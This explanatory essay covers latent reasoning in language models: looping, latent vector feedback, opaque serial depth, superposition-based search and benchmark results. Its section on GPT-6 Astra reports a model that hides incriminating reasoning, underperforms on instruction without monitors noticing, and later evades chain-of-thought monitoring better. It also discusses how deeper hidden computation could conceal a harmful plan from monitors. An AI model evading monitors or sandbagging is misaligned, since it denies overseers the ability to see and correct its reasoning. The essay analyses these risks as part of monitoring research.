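Scott Alexander explains looping with a four-layer model on his blog Astral Codex Ten. If the model runs layers 2 and 3 three times before layer 4, the order is 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, for a depth of eight. He points out that a repeated layer is worth less than a new one because it applies the same knowledge again, without adding weights that could store more.

Each loop also uses computation that could have gone to writing more tokens. This makes it harder to separate width from depth, because the answer depends on which model the looped model is compared with. A looped model that runs 32 layers three times for each of 1,000 tokens runs 96,000 layers in sequence, and so does an ordinary 32-layer model that writes 3,000 tokens. In this comparison, the looped model has no extra depth. It has replaced two of every three tokens with a full vector, so if it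 performs better, the wider channel inside the loop may be part of the reason.

Looping also has a limit that latent feedback doesn't have. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) discusses state tracking, which means keeping a running record of something that changes, such as the range of numbers still possible in a guessing game. If each new record has to build on the previous one, it must sit at least one layer higher. A 32-layer model can then make at most 32 updates. Three loops raise the limit to 96, and adding more loops raises it further but never removes it. With feedback across tokens, the record returns to the bottom layer each time, so the updates can continue for as long as the text does.

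Some records don't need this many layers. If a model can merge two updates into one, it can merge 1,000 updates in pairs, then keep merging the results in pairs until one is left, which takes about ten rounds. Mozer and colleagues cite a proof that a number of layers proportional to log n is enough for some tasks with n steps. They caution that the proof shows only that such solutions exist, and that training may not find them.

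### Measuring the depth between readable steps

Layers are a crude unit of depth because designs differ in what they put into a layer. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) uses a smaller unit. It breaks a network down into a circuit of gates, each of which performs a simple operation, such as addition or multiplication, on at most two numbers. The circuit's depth is the number of gates along its longest path. Adding up 4,096 numbers takes a depth of 12, because the circuit can add pairs at the same time, halving the count at each step, and log₂ 4,096 = 12.

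Many circuits can compute the same function, so the depth of a network f is

Depth(f) = min over circuits C for f of (longest path in C).

The number of gates in C may grow only polynomially with the network's parameter count. Otherwise, a huge table listing the right output for every possible input would count as a shallow circuit for any function.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define opaque serial depth as the greatest depth of computation between one interpretable point and the next. They usually treat the tokens that a model reads and writes as the interpretable points. Finding the shallowest possible circuit is generally impractical, so they calculate upper bounds from a circuit they know works. For Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum text lengths, these bounds range from 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter model to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model.

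They also derive how depth grows in different designs. With L layers, vectors of D numbers and T tokens, one ordinary forward pass has a depth on the order of

L · (log T + log D).

If continuous thoughts do not count as interpretable, a model that feeds back N of them in a row has N times the opaque serial depth of a single forward pass. This depth barely depends on bandwidth, because the length of the vector appears only inside a logarithm, so doubling it adds just a few gates per layer.

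The result depends heavily on what counts as interpretable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave this partly to judgement. Redwood Research posted a stricter rule in September 2026, which Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, have since developed into a paper. A point in the computation counts as readable under three conditions:

- Its outputs began as imitations of material that people can understand, such as text, code or images.
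- Developers have not added new kinds of output since, such as vectors or invented symbols.
- Developers have not changed the model so that it treats those outputs as a different kind of data.

Sheffield and colleagues also replace the vague limit on the circuit's size with a fixed one of 10²⁶ gates, and let each gate compute any function of two 32-bit values. For a standard transformer with vectors of d numbers and a text of S tokens, they give the approximation

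depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where the brackets mean rounding up. For Llama-3.1-8B at its full context of 131,072 tokens, the formula gives 32 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 2,624. No open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000, and Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any company's private model had more than twice that.

Sheffield and colleagues' rule can assign a high depth to a very narrow channel. In abstract chain of thought, a model reasons in additional tokens that have no human meaning. Each one carries no more bits than an ordinary token from a vocabulary of the same size, but the depth adds up over the whole chain because nobody can read the tokens. By contrast, a written chain of thought that turns into gibberish during training still counts as text. Sheffield and colleagues accept these results because they want developers to be able to calculate the depth before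 training a model.

### Why latent feedback can be both shallow and deep

Wang and colleagues state that latent feedback adds no asymptotic depth when a model generates text, while Sheffield and colleagues place the same design among those that increase depth the most. The two statements are compatible because they refer to different paths.

Wang and colleagues measure the whole path from the start of the answer to its end. Passing T tokens through L layers takes on the order of T · L sequential steps, with or without feedback. Sheffield and colleagues measure only the longest stretch that avoids text. In an ordinary model, that stretch ends at every token. With latent feedback, the vector bypasses each token, so the stretch continues through all T passes.

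If Llama-3.1-8B used latent feedback, seven tokens would raise its opaque depth from 2,624 to about 18,400, higher than that of any open model that reasons in text. After 1,000 tokens, it would be about 2.6 million. The total number of sequential operations would hardly change.

The total path is the more useful measure for the bandwidth argument. If a model does better with feedback while writing the same number of tokens, the improvement can't come from a longer chain of operations. It comes from the model's ability to continue working on results it never wrote down, as the argument predicts.

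Wang and colleagues also let their model make two or three passes over the question, as it does over the text in training. The extra passes deepen the computation before the first word of the answer, so scores from these runs combine the effects of a wider channel and deeper computation. Only runs with a single pass over the question isolate the effect of the wider channel during generation.

### The reports about GPT-6 Astra

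The distinction became a public issue in September 2026, when OpenAI was about to release its model GPT-6 Astra. According to The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, a technique that improved the model also causes it to reveal less of its thinking. The report relied on an unnamed source with knowledge of Astra's development, who identified the technique as recurrent depth, another name for looping, as Hashim (2026) recounts in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*

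Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation graph "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". He neither confirmed nor denied that Astra uses loops. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders can't convert this into a number of layers. Alexander guesses 120 layers as an illustration, which would allow Astra up to 240. Sheffield and colleagues point out that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been no deeper than GPT-4, or somewhat shallower, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as them and still fit Pachocki's description.

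If The Information's report is right, Astra performs more operations per token but still passes a token rather than a vector from one step to the next. It would then be an example of deeper computation, and its high scores would not be evidence that passing vectors between steps helps.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. It reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to underperform on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking text. The overview doesn't attribute any of this to the model's architecture.

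Accounts of the cause conflict. Pachocki wrote that monitoring was fragile and getting worse for reasons unrelated to changes in architecture (his full post appears in Chinese in 凤凰网's *OpenAI首席科学家回应“AI推理不透明”争议*, 2026). Sheffield and colleagues call the cause unclear but think the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. Sify reports that the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka considers the link to looping much weaker than some headlines suggested. In November 2026 the Russian business magazine Инк described an OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to Astra that lists architectural decisions as a cause, along with growing capability, training methods and pressure to save computation. That seems to conflict with Pachocki's earlier statement, but a second-hand summary can't show how much weight the study gives to each cause.

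The trend has continued. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra acknowledges that the model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

### How much of the reasoning people can still read

Wider channels and deeper passes hide reasoning in different ways. With filler tokens, the calculation doesn't appear in the text, but the model can hide only as much sequential work as fits into one pass. Someone with access to the hidden states may be able to follow the calculation. Brauer and colleagues recovered the intermediate values in 82% to 94% of cases by giving another language model a list of tokens that the logit lens picked out. But their tasks had short, definite intermediate results, and looser reasoning would probably be harder to decode.

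Looping preserves the chain of thought but allows more computation between its tokens. Alexander imagines a harmful plan that takes 1,000 layers of processing to work out. A model with 100 layers has to write down its progress about ten times, and each time a monitor might catch the plan. A model that reaches 1,000 layers by looping could finish the plan before it writes anything, but so could an ordinary model with 1,000 layers. On this view, the danger comes from depth, however developers achieve it, and doubling the depth is comparable to past growth in the number of layers.

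Greenblatt was far more alarmed. He said that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*, citing TechCrunch, reports that his main fear is that developers will extend the method until all or nearly all of a model's reasoning is hidden. That fear is mainly about models after Astra. Everything that Pachocki and Alexander say is compatible with a modest number of loops, but later models could still use many more.

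Alexander sees two obstacles to that. Every extra loop leaves less computation for writing tokens, so at some point more loops stop helping. Models also learn to reason largely from human writing, and developers don't yet know how to train a model to think for an unlimited time without it. Neither obstacle is necessarily permanent. Sheffield and colleagues add that even doubling depth through loops equals years of growth at the previous pace.

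Latent feedback is harder to judge from the text alone, because the chain of thought may look as clear as before without showing how much the vectors contributed. The stretch of hidden computation also grows with every token, whereas in a looped model it has a fixed maximum length that developers can publish.

Measuring only the depth of computation misses some of the risk. Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge that their measure would not change if models with long hidden computations switched from exchanging text to exchanging vectors, even though people would lose the messages as evidence. Estimating how much reasoning stays hidden therefore requires tracking what passes between models as well as how long each can compute without writing.

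Pachocki has since become more pessimistic about current methods. In November 2026, he wrote that he expects them to degrade further, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. He proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far they develop their models until they have better ways to monitor them, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

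## Can one vector follow several lines of reasoning at once?

Some choices in a reasoning problem turn out to be right or wrong only several steps later. In a written chain of thought, the model has to name one option before pursuing it, and if that option fails, it must notice and go back. A vector could instead hold all the open options at once, so that each step advances every branch of the search. This is the main use researchers have proposed for a vector's extra capacity, because it would let the model use the additional bits to finish in fewer steps.

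The usual test problem is graph reachability. A directed graph is a set of points, called nodes, joined by one-way arrows, called edges. The model receives a list of edges, a starting node and two candidate nodes, and must identify which candidate can be reached from the starting node by following the arrows.

### A small search by hand

Suppose the edges are A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E, E→G and H→K. The search starts at A, and the candidates are G and K. Each node has its own unit vector, written u_A, u_B and so on, and these vectors are all at right angles to one another. Each step keeps the nodes already in the vector, adds every node one arrow away from them, and rescales the result to length 1.

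| Step | Nodes in the vector | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | u_A |
| 1 | A, B, C | (u_A + u_B + u_C) / √3 |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E | (u_A + u_B + u_C + u_D + u_E) / √5 |
| 3 | A, B, C, D, E, G | (u_A + u_B + u_C + u_D + u_E + u_G) / √6 |

After three steps, the vector has a component of 1/√6 (about 0.41) in the direction of G and none in the direction of K, so the answer is G.

A text chain that names one node at a time could write "C, E, G", which also takes three steps. If it tries B first, it reaches the dead end at D and has to go back, so it writes "B, D, C, E, G", which takes five. The vector saves steps only when the text takes wrong turns, but wrong turns can add many steps. If every node leads to two new ones and the target is ten levels down, there are 2,046 nodes below the start. An unlucky text search could name most of them, while the vector still needs ten steps.

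In a graph with 100 nodes, naming one node takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits, while a vector that can mark any subset of the nodes carries up to 100 bits.

### A two-layer network that does this

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, prove that a transformer with only two layers can carry out this search. In their construction, the continuous thought after c steps is

t_c = (1/√|V_c|) · Σ u_v, summed over all nodes v in V_c,

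where V_c is the set of nodes within c arrows of the start and |V_c| is their number.

Each edge in the prompt is three tokens: its source, its target and a marker. The first layer copies the source and target into separate parts of the vector at the marker. In the second layer, the current thought attends to every marker whose source it contains and retrieves the targets. This works because the product of t_c and u_v is positive if v is in the set and zero otherwise. A thought containing B and C, for example, attends to B→D and C→E and collects D and E in the same step. Attention also gives the irrelevant edges a little weight, so the feed-forward part removes any node below a small threshold and sets the rest to equal strength. To answer, the model compares the final thought with the two candidates.

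By the theorem, one fixed set of weights gives the right answer for every graph up to a chosen size, as long as the number of thoughts exceeds the graph's diameter, D, the greatest distance between two connected nodes. The theorem assumes a maximum input length and exactly perpendicular embeddings for the whole vocabulary. Such embeddings need at least one dimension per token, and the construction keeps three of these spaces side by side, so the vector must be more than three times as long as the vocabulary. For Llama 3's vocabulary, that means about 385,000 numbers instead of 4,096. Zhu and colleagues point out that nearly perpendicular directions would allow a shorter vector, though the branches would then interfere with one another.

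The best result known for text is that a constant-depth transformer can solve the problem with on the order of n² tokens, where n is the number of nodes. Nobody has shown that text needs that many. Zhu and colleagues leave a lower bound to future work, so they have proved that D vectors are enough, but not that a similar number of tokens is too few.

### How many branches fit into how many numbers?

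Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Chain of Thought Enables Parallel Exploration and Reasoning*, measure how the number of branches a model can follow depends on the length of its vectors. They train small models to put a plus or minus sign in front of each number in a list so that the total is as small as possible without falling below zero. For 2, 1 and 4, the answer is −2 − 1 + 4 = 1. The running total after the first number is 2 or −2, and after the second it is −3, −1, 1 or 3. Each possible total has its own token, and an intermediate thought is a weighted average of these tokens' embeddings.

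During training, the target for each thought is an average over a chosen number of sign sequences. With one sequence, this is an ordinary text chain. A list of four numbers has 16 possible sign sequences, so averaging over 16 includes them all. The table shows accuracy for different vector lengths.

| Sign sequences in the average | 16 numbers per vector | 24 numbers | 32 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
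| 1 | 55.5% | 70.4% | 84.9% |
| 4 | 64.2% | 88.3% | 99.0% |
| 8 | 67.4% | 95.8% | 99.1% |
| 16 | 55.3% | 96.6% | 98.9% |

The shortest vectors benefit from following eight sequences, but the benefit disappears with 16, when a single thought has to hold up to eight different totals. For vectors of 32 numbers, four sequences are enough. But the training targets for four and eight sequences include only the sequences whose final totals are closest to zero. Choosing these requires solving the puzzle first, so part of the benefit comes from better guidance.

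A vector of several thousand numbers should easily hold eight totals. Whether it can hold enough for larger searches depends on how often different branches reach the same total. With 20 single-digit numbers, there are 524,288 ways to choose the first 19 signs, but they produce at most 172 different totals. If each number is in the millions, few branches share a total, so the number of different totals nearly doubles with each added number. Gozeten and colleagues also prove that a one-layer transformer can solve the puzzle, but only with a long enough vector, so the proof doesn't avoid this growth.

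They consider a second method, which draws K tokens at each step and averages their embeddings. They prove that, under suitable conditions, this method is as powerful as combining the results of K separate text chains. This suggests that it would be fairer to compare the vector with K text chains than with one. Running K chains in parallel takes more computation but no more sequential steps, and in their experiments the text model approached the continuous model's accuracy when it had several attempts. However, separate chains would do poorly on the ten-level graph. If only one path leads to the target, a chain that guesses at every fork has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching it.

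A sum of directions works for both problems because each branch is a single label, either a node or a total. But many lines of reasoning have several parts that belong together. Suppose one line assumes x = 3 and y = 5, while another assumes x = 4 and y = 2. Adding the directions for these four statements gives the same vector as if one line had assumed x = 3 and y = 2, and the other x = 4 and y = 5. To keep the lines apart, the model needs separate directions for combinations of statements, which take up more of the vector's capacity.

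### Fewer steps, and the value of chance

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) extends the comparison from reachability to any calculation made up of small operations with known dependencies. The size of such a calculation is its number of operations. Its depth, as in a circuit, is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each depends on the one before. For example, adding eight numbers in pairs has a size of seven and a depth of three.

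They prove that a text chain can complete a calculation by writing down one result at a time, which takes steps in proportion to the calculation's size. Latent reasoning needs steps only in proportion to the calculation's depth, or number of levels, because one hidden state can hold all the results from a level. The proof assumes numbers with on the order of log n bits, where n is the length of the input, and allows a different model for each input length. The latent model may also need many more parameters, in proportion to the calculation's size. When they restate the result for logic circuits, the length of the vector also grows with the number of gates, so a circuit with a million gates could need vectors of around a million numbers.

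To show that latent reasoning has a strict advantage, Xu and Sato limit both methods to a number of steps on the order of (log n)ᵏ. Latent reasoning then solves exactly the problems in the class TCᵏ, which are those that circuits of polynomial size and depth of order (log n)ᵏ can solve using gates that test how many of their inputs are on. Text chains with the same number of steps solve only problems in TCᵏ⁻¹, a class contained in TCᵏ. The advantage is strict only if the two classes differ, which is a standard but unproven assumption in complexity theory.

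Text has an advantage of its own when a problem calls for random trials. Someone who wants to estimate how many settings of a row of switches turn on a lamp can try settings at random and count the successes. Computer scientists call a method of this general kind an FPRAS if, for any chosen ε and δ, it satisfies

Pr[(1 − ε) · f(x) ≤ estimate ≤ (1 + ε) · f(x)] ≥ 1 − δ,

where f(x) is the true count, and if its running time grows only polynomially with the length of the input, 1/ε and log(1/δ). A text chain can write down a random trial and check it in later steps. Coconut's thoughts involve no random draws.

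Xu and Sato prove that for some counting problems, a text chain with polynomially many steps can provide such an estimate, but no deterministic latent chain of polynomial length can. They prove a similar result for drawing solutions at random with equal probability. Both results depend on the unproven assumption that, for a broad family of counting problems, randomised methods can approximate some counts that deterministic methods can't. The text chain's advantage comes from its randomness, so the theorem wouldn't apply to a latent model that drew random numbers between its thoughts. The averaged draws used by Gozeten and colleagues already introduce this kind of randomness.

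The experiments in the paper used looped transformers, which were easier to train than Coconut. On a reachability task with 32 nodes, a looped model reached 99.0% accuracy with six loops, while a text chain reached 88.2% with 32 steps and 100% with 64. For edit distance, the cost of turning one string into another, text eventually did better, reaching 94.8% with 64 steps compared with 90.7% for the looped model with eight loops. On a task of colouring a graph at random, the text model also came closer to producing all valid colourings equally often. However, a looped model updates the vectors at every position in each loop, so it can spread its branches over many vectors. Its success is therefore good evidence for parallel steps but weak evidence that one vector can hold all the branches.

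### Small models that learn to search

The theorems show that suitable weights exist. To see whether training produces them, Zhu and colleagues used part of ProsQA, a set of logic questions that Hao and colleagues had used to test Coconut. The statements in each question form a directed graph, and the model has to say which of two words the starting word leads to. Hao and colleagues' case studies on ProsQA had given preliminary evidence that a continuous thought can hold several candidate branches before the model answers.

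Zhu and colleagues used Coconut's method to train a two-layer model from scratch on questions that take three or four steps to answer. It got almost every answer right. A model of the same size that reasoned in text got about 75% right, no better than one that answered immediately. The training solutions contain only the correct path, so the text model probably had little practice in recovering from a wrong step.

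They then measured the attention from each continuous thought to different edges. "Newest nodes" in the table are those the search has just reached.

| Where the edge starts | First thought | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At a node not yet reached | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| At any reached node | 2.12 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| At one of the newest nodes | 2.12 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
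| At one of the newest nodes, on the correct path | 2.54 | 1.72 | 1.67 | 2.23 |

The model mostly attends to edges that continue the search, as expected from the construction, but it doesn't treat the branches equally. In the first thought, edges on the correct path receive 1.2 times as much attention as the average for the newest nodes, and by the fourth they receive 3.7 times as much. The variation around these averages is wide, but they suggest that the search starts broadly and then concentrates on the most promising branch. The overlap between the thoughts and the nodes' embeddings shows a similar preference.

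The preference might just reflect training on correct paths. To check, Zhu and colleagues trained another model to output one of the newest nodes at random at each stage, instead of the correct one. This model was almost as accurate, and its thoughts overlapped with the groups of nodes in much the same way.

*Emergence of Superposition* (2025) proposes an explanation for why such models keep several branches, based on a simplified two-layer transformer. Attention turns scores into weights, and one of these scores measures how strongly the model follows edges from its current nodes. Under mild assumptions, this score stays bounded during training. If it could grow without limit, a small difference between branches could give one of them nearly all the weight. The analysis covers only graph reachability, so it can't show that the same happens when a large model reasons about mathematics.

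### Large models mostly follow the strongest option

Evidence from large language models is less favourable. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) studied Soft Thinking, which feeds a blend of token embeddings back into a model without further training. The models relied mainly on the token with the most weight. Given a blend of 60% "add" and 40% "subtract", such a model makes its next prediction largely as if the input were only "add". That prediction is then fed back, and "subtract" soon drops out. The paper calls this feedback loop the "Greedy Pitfall".

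One test joined the strongest token from each blend into a text and compared it with what the model writes when it always picks the most probable token. The comparison used ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share. The overlap was significantly higher than for ordinary sampled text. The blends therefore led the model towards its most predictable line of reasoning, although they were meant to keep alternatives open.

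This may be because the models had never learned to interpret blends and had little to blend at most steps. About half the tokens in Qwen3-8B's reasoning, for example, were almost certain before the model wrote them.

Training could remove the first obstacle. Deng, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition*, cut written solutions into segments and train an encoder to compress each segment into a single blend of token embeddings. Each blend must contain enough information for the model to write the remaining steps. They then train the model to produce such blends itself, which makes its reasoning 2.7 to 5.5 times shorter. They conclude from further analysis that the result is a superposition of several reasoning chains rather than just a compressed version of one.

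That conclusion is difficult to establish from the blends alone, because each training target begins as a summary of one segment of one written solution. If a blend contains "x", "=" and "7", these may be three consecutive tokens from a single line of reasoning rather than three alternatives.

*MUX* (2026) shows that a blend can preserve the order of such tokens too. It gives each position in a short span its own weight, such as 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. With equal weights, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would produce the same blend. With these weights, if "dog" has a weight of 4/7, it came first, and a token with a total of 3/7 came both second and third. *MUX* proves that a reader can recover every span exactly if no two sets of positions have the same total weight.

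Exact recovery requires very high precision as spans get longer. A span of 20 tokens has about a million possible sets of positions, so some totals must differ by less than a millionth. *MUX* also proves that its blends can encode all the open branches of a search. A reader who knows only which tokens are in a blend therefore can't tell whether they form one line of reasoning or several.

### What a spread-out readout means

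Researchers often look for parallel reasoning by applying the logit lens to a continuous thought and checking how many tokens receive substantial probability. In *Lapras*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this with a model that answers questions about sensor recordings after six continuous thoughts. They converted the average entropy of the six readouts into an effective number of candidates, N_eff, using the same formula as the branching factor. On the only question they compared, N_eff was about 22 (4.5 bits), while a model that reasoned in text was close to certain at nearly all of its 140 steps. They also tracked the probabilities of the possible final answers on one example from each task. The latent model still gave a second answer meaningful probability until late in its reasoning, while the text model tended to commit to one answer at the first step.

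A high N_eff shows that the output matrix doesn't single out one next token, but the model may not be following 22 lines of reasoning. Some candidates may be near-synonyms, such as "rises", "increases" and "climbs", and others may be successive parts of the same thought. An ordinary model's top-layer state also spreads its probability over several tokens whenever the text could continue in different ways, and this doesn't prove that the model has worked out where each would lead.

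The readout may also misrepresent what the next step receives. In Lapras, the output matrix reads each thought before a small learned network transforms it and feeds it back. Removing this network lowered average accuracy by 6.2 percentage points. Training rewards the final answer and a close match with the hidden states of a text-reasoning model at the start of that answer, but it doesn't reward the thoughts for predicting particular tokens. A flat readout could therefore mean that the thought is in a form the output matrix was never trained to read. When Chen and colleagues decoded the thoughts as text, they found a description of the recording followed by inferences and an answer, which looks more like one line of reasoning than many.

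The same difficulty affects the Symbolic Index, which *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Zou, Xiong and Liu, 2026) defines as the probability of the most likely next token. Zou and colleagues treat a low value as a sign of exploration and prove that text chains explore poorly, meaning that their choices move arbitrarily far from an even spread over the valid options. But the proof assumes that training makes text chains nearly certain at each step, so the conclusion is close to the premise. The proof also covers only a single chain, and Zou and colleagues acknowledge that sampling several chains adds exploration.

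If a model follows several lines of reasoning at once, its next vector must contain the consequences of every option in the current one. An intervention could test this directly by removing B's direction from the first thought in the small graph above, which should make D disappear from the second thought and leave E in place. The attention measurements on ProsQA are closer to such a test than a vocabulary readout is, because they show the model attending to edges from several nodes at once. However, they come from a two-layer model trained only on this task.

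## Do models trained to feed vectors back perform better?

In December 2024, Hao and colleagues ran an early test with Coconut, training the small model GPT-2 on three sets of questions. GSM8K covers school mathematics, ProsQA requires graph searches, and ProntoQA gives a list of made-up rules and asks whether a statement such as "Stella is not floral" is true. On each set, the fully trained model used six continuous thoughts instead of the written solution.

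They also trained several variants to find out what the thoughts contribute. One went through the same training stages but had pause tokens in place of the thoughts. A pause token is filler with a learned embedding, so it carries no information about the question. Another variant had its written steps removed in the same stages, with nothing to replace them.

| Training | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
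|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 42.9% | 98.8% | 77.5% |
| Answers only | 16.5% | 93.8% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Coconut's stages with pause tokens | 24.1% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Coconut's stages with nothing added | 21.6% | 99.9% | 95.5% |
| Continuous thoughts without the stages | 14.4% | 52.4% | 76.1% |

On ProsQA, Coconut scored almost 20 points higher than written reasoning and answered about three times as fast. The model that wrote out its reasoning often invented rules or followed a path to the wrong word. But the model with pause tokens matched Coconut, and the one with nothing added was only 1.5 points behind. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from removing the written steps in stages, and very little from what the vectors carried.

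The vectors did matter on GSM8K, where Coconut scored 10 points higher than the model with pause tokens. It still scored almost 9 points below written reasoning, but it used only a third as many steps. The 10-point gap reflects both the information each vector carries and the fact that six thoughts in sequence allow a longer calculation than pause tokens or other filler.

Larger models gained less from Coconut. With one thought per written step, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 31.7% on GSM8K, compared with 26.0% for one that answers immediately. For 8-billion-parameter models, the scores were 43.6% and 42.2%. Hao and colleagues suspect that extensive training on text makes it harder for a model to switch to vectors.

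Later methods gave the vectors more guidance during training. CODI, which *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies alongside Coconut, trains a model to reason in continuous thoughts and to match some of the hidden states of a model that reasons in text. Like Coconut, it needs written solutions for training.

### Reinforcement learning with blended tokens

*Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (Butt, Kwiatkowski et al., 2025) removed that requirement and trained with chains of up to 512 vectors, compared with Coconut's six. Its vectors are blends of token embeddings, as in *Soft Thinking*.

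Reinforcement learning compares a model's different attempts at the same problem, and in text the attempts differ because the program samples the tokens. A chain of blends involves no random choices, so every attempt would be the same. Butt and colleagues therefore add noise:

next input = Σₖ p(k) · e(k) + σ · ε,

where the sum is the usual blend, ε is a vector of random numbers drawn from a bell curve, and σ sets the noise to about a third of the typical size of an embedding. When an attempt succeeds, training moves the model's blends towards the noisy inputs that it happened to receive.

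They compared this "soft" training with ordinary training on sampled tokens, and with a "fuzzy" version in which the blend puts nearly all its weight on one token before the noise is added. They used Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In most cases the three methods were about equally accurate on a single attempt. The soft and fuzzy models were more likely than the ordinary ones to get at least one right answer in 32 attempts.

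Butt and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on one set of math problems and tested it on MATH-500. Given 32 attempts at each problem, the model solved 78.7% of them after ordinary training, 81.5% after fuzzy training and 82.2% after soft training. But it had already solved 82.0% before this training. Soft training preserved the variety of approaches that ordinary training reduced, but added almost nothing to that variety.

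The largest difference also comes mainly from a drop after ordinary training. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 44.4% on MATH-500 before training on GSM8K, 20.2% after ordinary training, and 44.7% after soft training.

The results give reason to doubt that a wider channel produced these benefits. Fuzzy training did about as well as soft training, although its inputs are close to a single token plus noise. All the models, including those trained on blends, generally performed best when they reasoned in ordinary tokens at test time. Butt and colleagues also found no benefit from giving blends to models trained on ordinary tokens, although *Soft Thinking* had reported one. The noise may help simply by keeping a model from becoming overconfident.

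*Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens* (2025) likewise uses blends mainly to widen exploration during training, and the finished model writes ordinary text. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) makes a stronger claim in its title, that it surpasses reinforcement learning on ordinary tokens, but acknowledges that a model's reasoning can deteriorate or become repetitive when the model is given unfamiliar blends.

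### Training the full-bandwidth transformer

Latent feedback is a better test of the bandwidth argument because the model receives the vector as well as its written reasoning. Wang and colleagues tested it with 1-billion-parameter models that learned to use feedback during pretraining on general text. Each model feeds back its top-layer state, whose 1,536 numbers occupy 24,576 bits at 16 bits each. That is about 1,480 times the most that one token from the models' 100,352-entry vocabulary can carry.

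In training, each of the repeated passes over the text has to predict the next token. For K passes, the total error is

loss = loss₁ + (loss₂ + … + loss_K) / (K − 1).

The first term keeps the model able to work without feedback. The later terms teach it to use the states from the previous pass.

Extra passes slow training. On eight Nvidia B200 processors, a training step took 0.36 seconds with one pass, 0.75 with two and 1.13 with three. Wang and colleagues therefore use ordinary single passes for the first 75% of training. One of their two main schedules then uses two passes for most of the remaining training and three for a small share, which helps keep the feedback stable over long answers. This schedule averages 1.28 passes. The other uses three passes for the whole final quarter and averages 1.5, so training on 400 billion tokens takes as much computation as ordinary training on 600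 billion.

Once the model is in use, feedback requires two more matrix multiplications per token, which reduced generation speed by only 2.3% on one H100 processor.

In smaller experiments, Wang and colleagues found that the improvement was much smaller when they prevented errors in one pass from adjusting the hidden states from the previous pass. A model apparently has to learn to put useful content into its vectors as well as to read them. This fits Badger's finding that next-token prediction does little to train a model to pack information into a single vector. Introducing the extra passes earlier also helped, but required more compute. Alternating between single and multiple passes worked less well than keeping them in separate periods. Adding the vector to the token worked about as well as using the token as a gate.

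### How much is the feedback worth?

Wang and colleagues then tuned the models to follow instructions and tested them on GSM8K, MATH-500 and two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. A programming problem counts as solved if one of three attempts works. "Off" in the table means that the model was trained with feedback but answers without it. The last column is the plain average of the four scores.

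| Model and training text | Feedback | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 200 billion tokens | none | 62.9 | 42.4 | 37.2 | 38.6 | 45.3 |
| Standard, 400 billion | none | 68.4 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 40.3 | 50.0 |
| Standard, 1 trillion | none | 70.1 | 47.4 | 50.0 | 41.9 | 52.4 |
| Feedback, 200 billion, 1.28 passes | off | 64.5 | 43.8 | 42.5 | 38.4 | 47.3 |
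| Feedback, 200 billion, 1.28 passes | on | 67.9 | 45.6 | 45.1 | 39.8 | 49.6 |
| Feedback, 400 billion, 1.28 passes | off | 67.9 | 46.0 | 46.5 | 40.5 | 50.2 |
| Feedback, 400 billion, 1.28 passes | on | 71.0 | 45.4 | 47.2 | 40.6 | 51.1 |
| Feedback, 400 billion, 1.5 passes | off | 68.1 | 45.4 | 45.7 | 40.2 | 49.9 |
| Feedback, 400 billion, 1.5 passes | on | 70.7 | 49.0 | 46.4 | 41.4 | 51.9 |
| Feedback, 400 billion, 1.5 passes | on, with two passes over the question | 73.1 | 48.8 | 48.8 | 42.3 | 53.3 |

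The paper expresses the benefit as the amount of extra training text that a standard model would need to catch up, and it gives three different figures:

- About 1.5 times as much text is the overall claim in the abstract, for models that generate text at almost the usual cost.
- Twice as much applies to validation loss (the error in predicting unseen text) and to multiple-choice tests, when the model makes two or three passes over the question.
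- Up to five times as much applies to some mathematics and programming tests before instruction tuning.

The fivefold figure does not hold for the tuned models. With feedback on, the 200-billion-token model scores below the trillion-token standard model on all four tests. Interpolating between the averages of the standard models suggests that feedback helps the 200-billion-token model as much as training on 1.9 times as much text would. For the two 400-billion-token models, the estimates are 1.5 and 2.1 times. All three estimates use only one pass over the question.

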